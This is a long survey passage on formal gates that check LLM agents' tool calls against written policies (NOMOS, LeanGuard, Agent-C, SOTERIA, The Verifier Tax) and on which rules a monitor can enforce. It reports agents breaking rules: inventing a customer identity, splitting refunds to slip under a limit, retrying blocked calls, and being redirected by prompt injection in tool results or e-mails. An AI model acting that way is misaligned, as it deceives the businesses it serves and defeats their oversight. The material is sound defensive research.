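Agents could not bypass the filter because Dhuri ran each one in a container that could reach only the simulated service and the company that supplied its model. Even requests to the service from a script the agent wrote had to go through the filter. If an agent had open internet access, the filter would still protect the service as long as every route to the service led through it, but it would not affect what the agent sent elsewhere. A company could protect its booking system from a coding agent in this way, because the system accepts a limited set of requests and the company controls access to it. The filter would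 not check the agent's changes to files in its own workspace.

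## Compiling a written policy into a verified gate with NOMOS and LeanGuard

Hong and colleagues wrote their airline checks by hand, and someone has to revise that code whenever the airline changes its policy. Several research groups now have a language model translate the policy, while ordinary code enforces the result. Take the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" from the airline policy in τ²-bench. Turning it into a gate takes five steps:

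1. Extract the sentence from the policy as one that restricts an action.
2. Formalise it as a condition on a tool call. Here, the flight-change tool must not run if the booking's cabin is basic economy.
3. Check the rule for gaps, for contradictions with other rules, and for parts that cannot work, such as a condition on an argument the tool does not take.
4. Compile the rules into a program that returns "allow" or "refuse".
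5. Place that program between the model and its tools.

Mistakes in the second step are the hardest to find, because a rule with the wrong meaning can pass every later step without causing an error.

### Rules about events, arguments and order

The simplest rule language is the one in *AgentSpec* (2025). A rule has an event that triggers it, a condition and a response. In simplified notation, the lamp shop's refund rule would be:

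```
when:  the agent calls issue_refund
if:    amount > 50
then:  ask the manager to confirm
```

One of the responses an AgentSpec rule can trigger is to have the model re-examine its own action. A rule that uses this response supports the policy but does not enforce it.

*Progent* (2025) restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. A call that no permission covers gets a fallback response:

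```
allow issue_refund if amount <= 50
otherwise return "A manager must approve this refund"
```

In Progent, a language model can also write new permissions for each user request and revise them as tool results arrive. This keeps the agent's privileges small, but it creates a new target for prompt injection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that text planted in a tool result may lead the model to loosen the permissions.

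Permissions based on a request can also be too loose from the start. In a test for *NOMOS*, Progent's automatic version cut the success rate of attacks on a simulated banking agent from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 remaining successes came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill but did not name the account, so the generated permission did not distinguish the real payee from the attacker. NOMOS takes its rules from a written policy. Its banking rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The rule blocked every payment to the attacker, but also the payment of one of the two genuine bills.

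Other rules concern the order of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for these. The shop policy in τ-bench requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. Agent-C's rule for reading an order is roughly:

```
before( get_order_details(order_id),
        find_user_id_by_email(email) returned the owner of order_id )
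```

The policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode, so a complete rule would need a second alternative.

Agent-C checks a call while the model is still writing it. It passes the call and the history of earlier calls to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. It can redo a single argument with an open model, but it has to request the whole call again with a commercial one because providers do not expose the probabilities it needs.

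On τ-bench, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. The share of tasks they completed within the policy rose by 3.4 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively. Open models averaged 38% compliance without a guardrail and 82% with AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to stored records, such as an order's owner.

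### How NOMOS turns sentences into rules

The company Corners described NOMOS in October 2026. Before any translation, a person writes a fixed vocabulary of conditions that code can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The three τ²-bench domains share 34 of them. For each condition, the person lists which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads.

A language model then reads the policy and writes each rule in one fixed pattern, "block these tools when this condition holds." It cannot invent conditions. In an earlier version with free-form output, some rules were reversed and blocked exactly what the policy allowed. The fixed pattern eliminated that error. NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produce.

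Ordinary code does everything after that. Corners calls the next stage static verification, but it involves no mathematical proof. The code compares each rule with the list of tools to see whether the rule can work at all. It found several kinds of defect:

- The shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. No conversation could have got past its opening. The code repaired the rule by removing those two tools from it.
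- A rule requiring the customer's confirmation covered eight airline tools that only look things up or calculate, so customers would have had to approve a check of their flight's status.
- Some rules read an argument that their tool does not have, so the rule could never work as intended.

Such defects affected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the shop. Repairing and rejecting rules and merging duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules. In a separate extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not function. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator does not remove the need for these checks. The deadlock checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other.

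At run time, the gate accepts only tool results and the user's messages as evidence, so an agent's statement that the user has agreed has no effect. Each confirmation works only once, so an agent that retries a failed booking has to ask again.

Corners tested the gate with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, and counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, so part of its drop reflects less activity. Safe success, a better measure here, rose from 32.4% to 47.6% of airline runs. Outsiders can inspect the compiled rules but cannot rerun the compiler because Corners has not released it.

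### What LeanGuard proves

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, November 2026) presents a gate that rests on a proof. The researchers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems about their programs. A small checker confirms each proof. A language model drafted the rules for the three τ²-bench domains, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The result is 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines.

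A LeanGuard policy can contain three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition such as the customer's confirmation, and a forbid rules an action out. For a proposed call in context $c$, which includes the stored records and the history, the gate computes

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c)\;\wedge\;\text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

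The gate allows an action only if at least one permit $p$ holds, every applicable requirement $r$ holds, no forbid $f$ applies, and no part of the evaluation has failed. If an order's status is missing from the database, the last condition is false and the gate blocks the action.

Rules can refer to the past through three operators. *Previous* checks the last relevant event, *once* checks whether something has ever happened, and *since* checks whether a condition has held continuously from some event onwards. For example, a rule can use *once* to let the agent change an order only if it has already read that order's status.

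The main theorem is that, for every policy and every history, if the program returns "allow", the call satisfies the formula above under a separate mathematical definition of what the rule language means. Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, not during a conversation. The theorem rules out faults like the one in Gemini CLI's policy enforcer, which turned errors into approvals.

Like SoundGate's proofs, LeanGuard's guarantee assumes complete mediation. It also assumes that the code reading the company's database reports its contents correctly. The proof does not cover how a conversation is turned into a record that the customer agreed. In the experiments, another model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded an approval wrongly.

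### LeanGuard's results, and the actions it cannot model

Sankar and colleagues ran each of five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. When the gate refused an agent, it returned either a bare refusal or feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No gate | Gate, bare refusal | Gate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed calls that the Lean policy forbids | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
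| Task success, all domains | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telephone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Runs in which a model judge saw a breach of the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The 33 calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. The overall loss of 1.8 points with feedback could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but the loss of 3.8 points with a bare refusal probably is not (p = 0.007).

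Almost all of the downside is in the shop. This may be partly because the researchers made one shop rule stricter than the written policy, and that rule blocked 158 calls.

They also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of prompt-injection attacks, giving the agents permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks made directly through the user's request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because those tasks needed changes. The telephone company's harmless tasks rarely need changes, and success on them stayed at 75%. In all 289 runs where an attack still succeeded, the gate had allowed no change to any record, and the harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount.

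LeanGuard can judge a call only if it knows what the call would do. On DTap it refused 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects:

- 2,728 were shell commands.
- 1,143 were financial trades, mostly orders at the market price, whose cost nobody knows in advance.
- 1,082 were writes to the telephone company's records, for instance with fields that the researchers had not reviewed.

Refusing these calls is safe, but it makes LeanGuard unsuitable for a coding agent that works mainly through a shell.

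### Whether the formal rule means what the policy's authors meant

LeanGuard's theorem guarantees that the gate follows the Lean rules. If someone wrote one of those rules backwards, the theorem would still hold and the gate would enforce the wrong rule.

The figures most often cited on this problem come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests how well models translate descriptions of planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable puzzle, but only 24.8% described the right one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

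GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and current models probably do much better. Stacking blocks is also quite unlike a refund policy, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many of a company's rules would be mistranslated today. The more lasting finding is that a translation can be usable by a planner and still wrong, as about 70% of these were. Zuo and colleagues could detect the errors because they had a correct version of every puzzle to compare with, which a company translating its own policy does not have.

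There is less evidence on rules for agents. *NOMOS* cites AgentSpec's finding that rules a model wrote for agents controlling robots had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. They raised few false alarms but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

The shop's policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and this sentence shows how translations go wrong in practice.

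- Agent-C's published condition accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It does not test whether the card belongs to the customer. In τ-bench this does no harm, because the tool rejects payment methods outside the customer's profile, but another shop's tool might not.
- NOMOS ended up with no rule for the sentence. The hand-written rules that Corners used to count violations also covered it incompletely. Corners discovered this only when a second model reviewed a sample of 160 calls. Correcting this and one other omission raised the measured violation rate behind the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.
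- LeanGuard has a rule for it, which blocked 65 returns. In 64 of them, refunding to the original payment method would have made the call acceptable.

Writing rules by hand does not prevent such errors either. The airline policy lets customers in basic economy change their cabin, even though they cannot change their flights. NOMOS's rule for "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and the corresponding hand-written rule both block cabin changes as well as flight changes, so comparing the rules could not reveal the mistake.

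As a partial remedy, Corners replays the compiled rules over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. The telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, and the rule passed every static check. The replay exposed the error, because the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

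Corners flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in a replay of successful runs, so it missed the cabin error. A replay also can't find rules that are too weak. In a travel test, the policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule only checked that the user had asked for some change, so an attacker's event got through.

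Sometimes the written policy is ambiguous. Both the airline and the shop require an explicit "yes" before a change, but a customer might say it once for a list of three changes. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the ungated airline agent's changes broke the policy. If one "yes" covers the list, 36.8% did. The airline has to decide which rule it meant, because a translator can't determine that from the text.

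The other systems rely mainly on human review. Progent has tools that find type errors and overlapping conditions, but these tools don't check whether a rule has the intended meaning. LeanGuard depends on the researchers' corrections, and Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs do not catch errors in the translation. Some systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues ask a person to clarify ambiguous requirements, which reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

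Reviewing the extracted rules seems manageable at this scale. NOMOS stores each rule with its original policy sentence, and a person could compare ten airline rules with their sentences in an hour. Missing rules are harder to notice because they aren't on the list. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the shop policy's 12. The model judge's findings suggest that LeanGuard also missed rules. Some of the breaches the judge reported were its own mistakes, but others involved requirements that nobody had written in Lean, such as not transferring customers to a human too early.

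### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a stricter design, in which the agent must prove that each action is acceptable before taking it. The parties write a formal contract that specifies what must stay true throughout the work. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools, checks the proof that comes with each call, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

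In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip and a visa. Total spending must stay within €2,000 including fees, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10. When an e-mail tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent cannot prove that this complies with the contract, so the Airlock refuses without having to recognise the e-mail as an attack. The budget limit applies to total spending, so the agent cannot get around it by splitting a payment, unlike the lamp shop's limit, which four refunds of $45 got around.

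LeanGuard computes each verdict itself, so it can only enforce rules that a program can decide immediately. The Airlock only checks proofs, so a contract can contain any precise statement. However, the agent has to find the proof, and it can't take a harmless action if it fails to find one.

The guarantee still depends on the tool descriptions and contracts that people write. Each proof relies on a description of what the tools can do, and if it omits a booking fee, the agent could exceed the budget. The contract also cannot define a good hotel, so the parties choose a model and a prompt in advance and treat the model's rating as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common agreements such as payments and bookings, because the Airlock will enforce a badly written contract as strictly as a good one.

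## What an agent does after an action is blocked

When a gate blocks a payment or a cancellation, the customer's task is still unfinished. The agent may find a permitted way to finish it, hand over to a person, repeat the call or give up. In two experiments from 2026, agents differed widely in how often they finished tasks within the rules. Small open models with a language-model verifier almost never did so in one experiment. In the other, stronger models had a verified plan and a symbolic check, and the best finished about 90% of customer-service tasks within the rules.

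### Success, safe success and unsafe success

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, split the usual success rate in two. For each of $n$ episodes, let $R_i$ be 1 if the database ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise. Let $V_i$ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule on the way. Then

$$\text{success}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i,\qquad \text{safe success}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i(1-V_i),$$

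and unsafe success is the difference between the two.

Suppose the lamp shop's agent handles ten refund requests, and six end with the correct refund. In four of those six, the agent paid before the customer confirmed, which the policy forbids. The success rate is 60%, the safe success rate is 20% and the unsafe success rate is 40%. These rates leave out any violations in the four failed episodes, so the shop also needs to count violations separately.

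Now the shop adds a gate that refuses any unconfirmed refund. Unsafe success drops to zero, but safe success depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If it asks each customer to confirm and tries again, safe success rises to 60%. If it gives up, safe success stays at 20% and overall success falls to 20%.

### Almost no safe success with or without a verifier

Sah and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, two small open models, on all of τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. They compared three designs and ran every task three times with each, for 2,970 episodes in total:

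- In Tool-Calling, the model calls tools directly and nothing checks the calls.
- In Triad, the same model plays three roles. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
- Triad-Safety is the same, except that the verifier's prompt also contains rules from the company's policy.

After a rejection, the actor gets the reason and can revise its proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the scaffold carries out the last proposal anyway so that the episode can continue.

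The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. Sah and colleagues write of 94% of episodes in their introduction, but their calculation counts individual proposals. Safe success nevertheless stayed below 5% in most settings:

| | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
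| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In these figures, the verifier hardly helped. Safe success was already close to zero without it, so the figures are not evidence that checking actions made safe success worse.

The two designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as plain tool calling. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, but part of it comes from the planner, so the verifier alone adds less.

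The recovery figures also need careful reading. Sah and colleagues define recovery as the chance that an episode succeeds after at least one intervention, whether or not it broke a rule. It ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero for some rejections on shop tasks, where one rate of zero is based on only three episodes. Across both designs with a verifier, 18.7% of episodes with only a rejection succeeded, compared with 21.3% of episodes with no rejection or tool error. A rejection made little difference because these models failed about four tasks in five even without an interruption.

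### Invented customers

The most common violation was using an identifier that the agent had made up. In one shop episode without a verifier, the customer didn't want to share identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted this identity and the episode counted as a success. They found such violations in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes. Each design accounts for a third of those episodes, so even the designs with a verifier, taken together, must have had such a violation in at least 90% of their episodes.

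The verifier's prompt helps explain this. It required the verifier to approve every tool that searches for a customer, including when the agent looked up John Doe, because the agent needs those tools to establish who the customer is. The 94% interception rate also can't include most of these violations, since Triad-Safety recorded only 157 interventions in GPT-OSS-20B's 345 shop episodes.

Sah and colleagues instead propose a symbolic check that would reject any identifier not found in an earlier tool result. The check would need an exception for details the customer supplies, which the code would have to take from the customer's own messages.

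There are also reasons to doubt the exact figures. The annotated example of a safe recovery in *The Verifier Tax* shows GPT-OSS-20B declining an airline refund under Triad-Safety, but the results table gives that combination a safe success rate of 0.0%. The example may come from a separate run, or the script that counted violations may have been stricter than the annotation. In another set of shop runs with the same model and turn limit, success was 3.2% instead of about 21%. Sah and colleagues say the two sets are not directly comparable because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain.

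### Why this verifier was a supporting mechanism

The verifier in Triad-Safety used the same model as the actor, so the two were likely to share blind spots. Under the three-rejection rule, an actor that repeated a forbidden call often enough would get it executed, even if the verifier correctly rejected it every time.

The fallback rarely mattered. Only 28 episodes, fewer than 1.5% of those with a verifier, reached three rejections in a row, and one of them succeeded. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the scaffold had ended those episodes instead, success rates changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The fallback therefore doesn't explain the low rate of safe success, but because of it, the experiment can't show what happens to an agent when blocks are never lifted.

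Other systems, like Claude Code's auto mode, turn to a person when retries run out. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a call that still breaks a rule after the last retry stays blocked, and a person receives the full history.

### Planning before the first tool call

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, have the agent plan its work before it calls any tool. In a one-time setup, a language model drafts formal rules from the written policy and people correct them, which took a few hours for each benchmark. The airline's flown-flight rule, for example, becomes:

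$$\forall c\in\text{Cancel}\;\;\exists c'\in\text{NoFlown}:\; c'\prec c\,\wedge\,\text{booking}(c')=\text{booking}(c)\,\wedge\,\text{result}(c')=\text{true}$$

Every cancellation $c$ needs an earlier check $c'$ of the same booking that found no flown flights. The system, called SOTERIA, then handles a customer's request in these steps:

1. The model writes a plan, which is a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. It can build the plan from ready-made procedures, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding.
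2. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, examines every path through the plan. Each call must meet its tool's requirements, the plan must never get stuck, and no path may break a policy rule.
3. If the plan fails, the model receives the error and repairs the plan, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one.
4. The agent starts work with the remaining steps of the plan in view. It is free to depart from them.
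5. Before each tool call, a symbolic monitor adds the call to the record of earlier calls and tests the rules. It blocks the call if the result would break one.
6. After a block, the agent sees the reason and the steps still open to it.

Suppose the agent tries to cancel without first checking whether the customer has already flown any of the flights. The monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent runs the check, finds that the customer hasn't flown any of them, and repeats the cancellation, which the monitor now allows.

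If no call can bypass the monitor, using a partly verified plan in step 3 is much safer than accepting a rejected action, because the monitor still checks every call.

### SOTERIA's results

He and colleagues used 207 tasks, of which 164 were the airline and shop tasks of τ²-bench. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a test of long jobs with files, documents and a terminal. They compared SOTERIA with four baselines: no guardrail, NeMo Guardrails with a language model judging each call, AgentSpec, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which also checks formal conditions at run time. This table gives the safe success of the best baseline in each case, followed by SOTERIA's:

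| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

Averaged over the twelve combinations, safe success rose from 27.5% to 46.9%. No baseline obeyed all the rules in more than 93% of tasks. SOTERIA had no violations because, as with Hong and colleagues' guardrails, the same rules were used to block calls and to count violations. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones.

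The main results come from one run per task. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three plan repairs instead of eight to save money. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. SOTERIA still had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

On Toolathlon, the gain depends on what counts as a violation. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, so an agent that writes a correct file and stops has broken it. Without guardrails, Opus completed 30.2% of these tasks, but only 11.6% while following every rule. With SOTERIA, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. A company that considered the read-back optional might prefer the agent without guardrails.

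SOTERIA cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent on the airline and shop tasks, largely because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, it cost less than the unguarded agent for all four models.

### What accounts for the different results

The two experiments used different models, tasks and rules, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap in their results. Comparisons within these and other studies give some idea of what mattered.

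Much of the gap probably comes from model strength. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 64% of SOTERIA's airline tasks, more than twice the rate that either model in *The Verifier Tax* achieved on the older version of the benchmark. With SOTERIA, Opus reached 90% safe success on the shop tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini reached only 35%.

The type of check explains the absence of violations. He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time in the airline test:

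| | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| + ready-made procedures | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + run-time monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Proving the plan correct had little effect by itself, since the agent could still depart from it. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero and produced the largest gain in safe success. Gemini's overall success rate stayed at 62% when He and colleagues added the monitor, so the monitor turned unsafe successes into safe ones, as in the shop example where the agent asks for confirmation and tries again. He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helps guide the agent after a block.

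The plan also helped when nothing had been blocked. In one shop task, the unguarded Opus made 11 lookups, identified the right product, and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, but in all of them when given a plan that named the change.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of guidance better. Its agents had to take a precaution before acting, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and the scanner failed the first three times. Two arms had the same tools and the same gate, which blocked unprotected actions. In one arm the gate gave only a generic message, and in the other it also explained how to recover. Guidance raised safe completion from 9 of 35 runs to 21 of 33 for GPT-4o mini, and from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35 for DeepSeek Flash. Two other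 models gained little, one because it already finished nearly every task. Neither arm had any unprotected actions in 576 runs, while the unguarded agents had 97 in 288.

Feedback had a smaller effect on the Qwen models that Sankar and colleagues tested with LeanGuard. After a bare refusal, the agents often sent the same call again. Naming the broken rule and adding a hint cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that an agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

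Only 252 of LeanGuard's 1,613 policy refusals were due to an argument that the agent could have changed. In the other cases, the agent needed to take an earlier step, get the customer's approval, use a different tool or make no call at all. For the 252, Sankar and colleagues used Lean to search for a similar call and prove that the policy permits it. Lean found such a call in 88 cases, typically within 2 milliseconds. The researchers ran this search on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received a suggested call.

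In *ToolSafe* (2026), ending the whole run at the first sign of danger noticeably lowered the completion of harmless tasks, while returning feedback to the agent improved both safety and completion. Reviewers found that the learned guardrails for coding agents in *AgentGuard* (2026) made 129 runs safer, and that the agent still did all the harmless work in 100 of those. Across all runs, the agent dropped work it could have done safely in 55. Anthropic states that after a block in auto mode, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, but it gives no rate.

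These results agree with tests in which symbolic checks guarded airline and car tools without reducing task success. *The Verifier Tax* gives reason for caution about weak models that check their own work, but it is poor evidence that strict gates prevent agents from finishing tasks.

### How certain the field's main claims are

Dantas and colleagues treat the verifier tax as the most important single-study result in their systematic review of 38 studies. They rated the evidence for nine claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine with four levels (High, Moderate, Low and Very Low). Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of these problems in its evidence: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, unrealistic test conditions and too little data. A Very Low rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

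| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | Moderate |
| Models' translations into temporal logic are over 90% valid in form | Moderate |
| Only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning | Very Low |
| Run-time enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | Very Low |
| Blocking actions reduces safe success (the verifier tax) | Very Low |
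| A check of an agent's workflow finds structural defects in under a second | Very Low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms | Very Low |
| A model's criticism of its own work improves plans by about 20% | Very Low |
| Models produce correct proofs for 86% of a set of test programs | Very Low |

GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and Dantas and colleagues advise stricter readers to lower every rating by one level. By these ratings, the claim that enforcement works perfectly in closed domains is as uncertain as the claim that there is a verifier tax.

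The wording of the verifier-tax claim is also a problem. Safe success in *The Verifier Tax* did not fall when Sah and colleagues added a verifier, so the study does not support even a tentative claim of a reduction. Dantas and colleagues also attribute the result to agents inventing identifiers to get around a block, but the John Doe episode came from the design without a verifier, where the agent had no block to get around.

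One person did the review's original screening, and a repeated search in September found 11 relevant papers that the corpus lacks, 10 of which existed before the original search. The original search ended in May, so the review does not cover SOTERIA. Under the review's criteria, the 1.7-fold gain would probably be marked down at least two levels because it comes from one study in simulated settings.

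## Which rules a gate can enforce for an e-mail and payments assistant

The gates in LeanGuard and SOTERIA blocked every violation of the rules that people had formalised for them. For some other rules no such gate can exist, however carefully someone writes the rule down. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out where the boundary lies, using the example of an assistant that sends e-mails and transfers money. The assistant has to follow three rules:

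- Never e-mail personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed total to the same recipient in one day.
- Send nothing more once the user has revoked access.

Ordinary code can enforce the transfer cap and the revocation rule exactly. The personal-data rule depends on what text means, so the gate has to rely on a judge, which sometimes makes mistakes.

### Bad prefixes, soundness and transparency

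A trace is the sequence of actions that have taken effect. It can be infinite in the theory, because an assistant has no fixed last action. A bad prefix is the beginning of a trace that breaks the rule whatever happens afterwards. If the rule caps transfers to any one person at $100 a day, transfers of $60 and $50 to the same person on the same day form a bad prefix, since no later action can undo them. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, so the violation happens at a definite moment.

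*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets two standards for a mechanism that enforces a rule, and Ray adapts them to agents. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if every action of an agent that obeys the rule goes through unchanged. A useful gate has to be both, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

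Formally, let $P$ be the set of infinite traces that obey the rule, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ actions of $x$. A finite sequence $u$ is a bad prefix if $uy\notin P$ for every continuation $y$. If the agent proposes the sequence $w$, let $g(w)$ be the trace that takes effect behind gate $g$. Then:

$$\text{safety:}\quad x\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists n\;\forall y:\;x_{\le n}\,y\notin P$$

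$$\text{soundness:}\quad \text{for every } w,\text{ no finite prefix of } g(w)\text{ is bad}$$

$$\text{transparency:}\quad w\in P\;\Rightarrow\;g(w)_{\le n}=w_{\le n}\text{ for every } n$$

### The transfer cap in numbers

With a cap of $100, the gate handles a series of transfers like this:

| Day | Proposed transfer | Recipient's total for the day if it goes through | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
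| Monday | $60 to Ana | $60 | Allow |
| Monday | $50 to Ana | $110 | Block |
| Monday | $40 to Ana | $100 | Allow |
| Monday | $50 to Ben | $50 | Allow |
| Tuesday | $50 to Ana | $50 | Allow |

The gate stores one total for each pair of recipient and day. The blocked transfer does not change Ana's total, so she can still receive $40 on Monday. Tuesday's transfers count towards a new total, so nobody has to reset Monday's at midnight. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date itself could book a payment under tomorrow's date.

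A running total also catches a payment the agent has split up, which the lamp shop's $50 check misses. It does not catch a payment split between two accounts of the same person if the gate counts each account as a separate recipient.

The revocation rule needs only a single yes-or-no record. Once the user revokes access, the gate blocks every later attempt to send.

### Why a gate can enforce only safety properties

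Under Ray's first theorem, a gate can be sound and transparent for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute whether a given history is still free of bad prefixes. The theorem excludes rules that no trace can satisfy. Ray proves it for simple gates that store a few values and some counters, then extends it to any gate that a computer can run.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate records what has taken effect and blocks an action exactly when it would complete a bad prefix. The gate is sound because no bad prefix takes effect. It is also transparent, because an obedient trace contains no bad prefix and so none of its actions are blocked.

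For the other half, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some trace breaks it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still continue in an obedient way. If the agent proposes this trace one action at a time, a transparent gate has to allow each action, because the history so far could belong to an obedient agent. The gate therefore allows the whole trace and is not sound. Ray shows that letting the gate decide at random or replace an action does not help.

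The theorem builds on Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, has almost the same form as the revocation rule. Schneider warns that such a rule works only if someone has identified every way to send a message. This is hard when an agent has a shell.

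Schneider also gives examples of rules that no monitor of this kind can enforce. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. The personal-data rule avoids this problem because it concerns the text of each e-mail, not what a recipient could infer from it.

A gate cannot enforce deadlines, because it cannot stop time from passing. "Answer every customer within an hour" is still a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment. This does not contradict Ray's theorem, which assumes that the gate can block every step in the trace.

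Most of the rules in the systems described so far are safety properties, the kind a gate can enforce. Ray puts AgentSpec and Progent in this category, and LeanGuard's rules also belong there because its operators refer only to the past.

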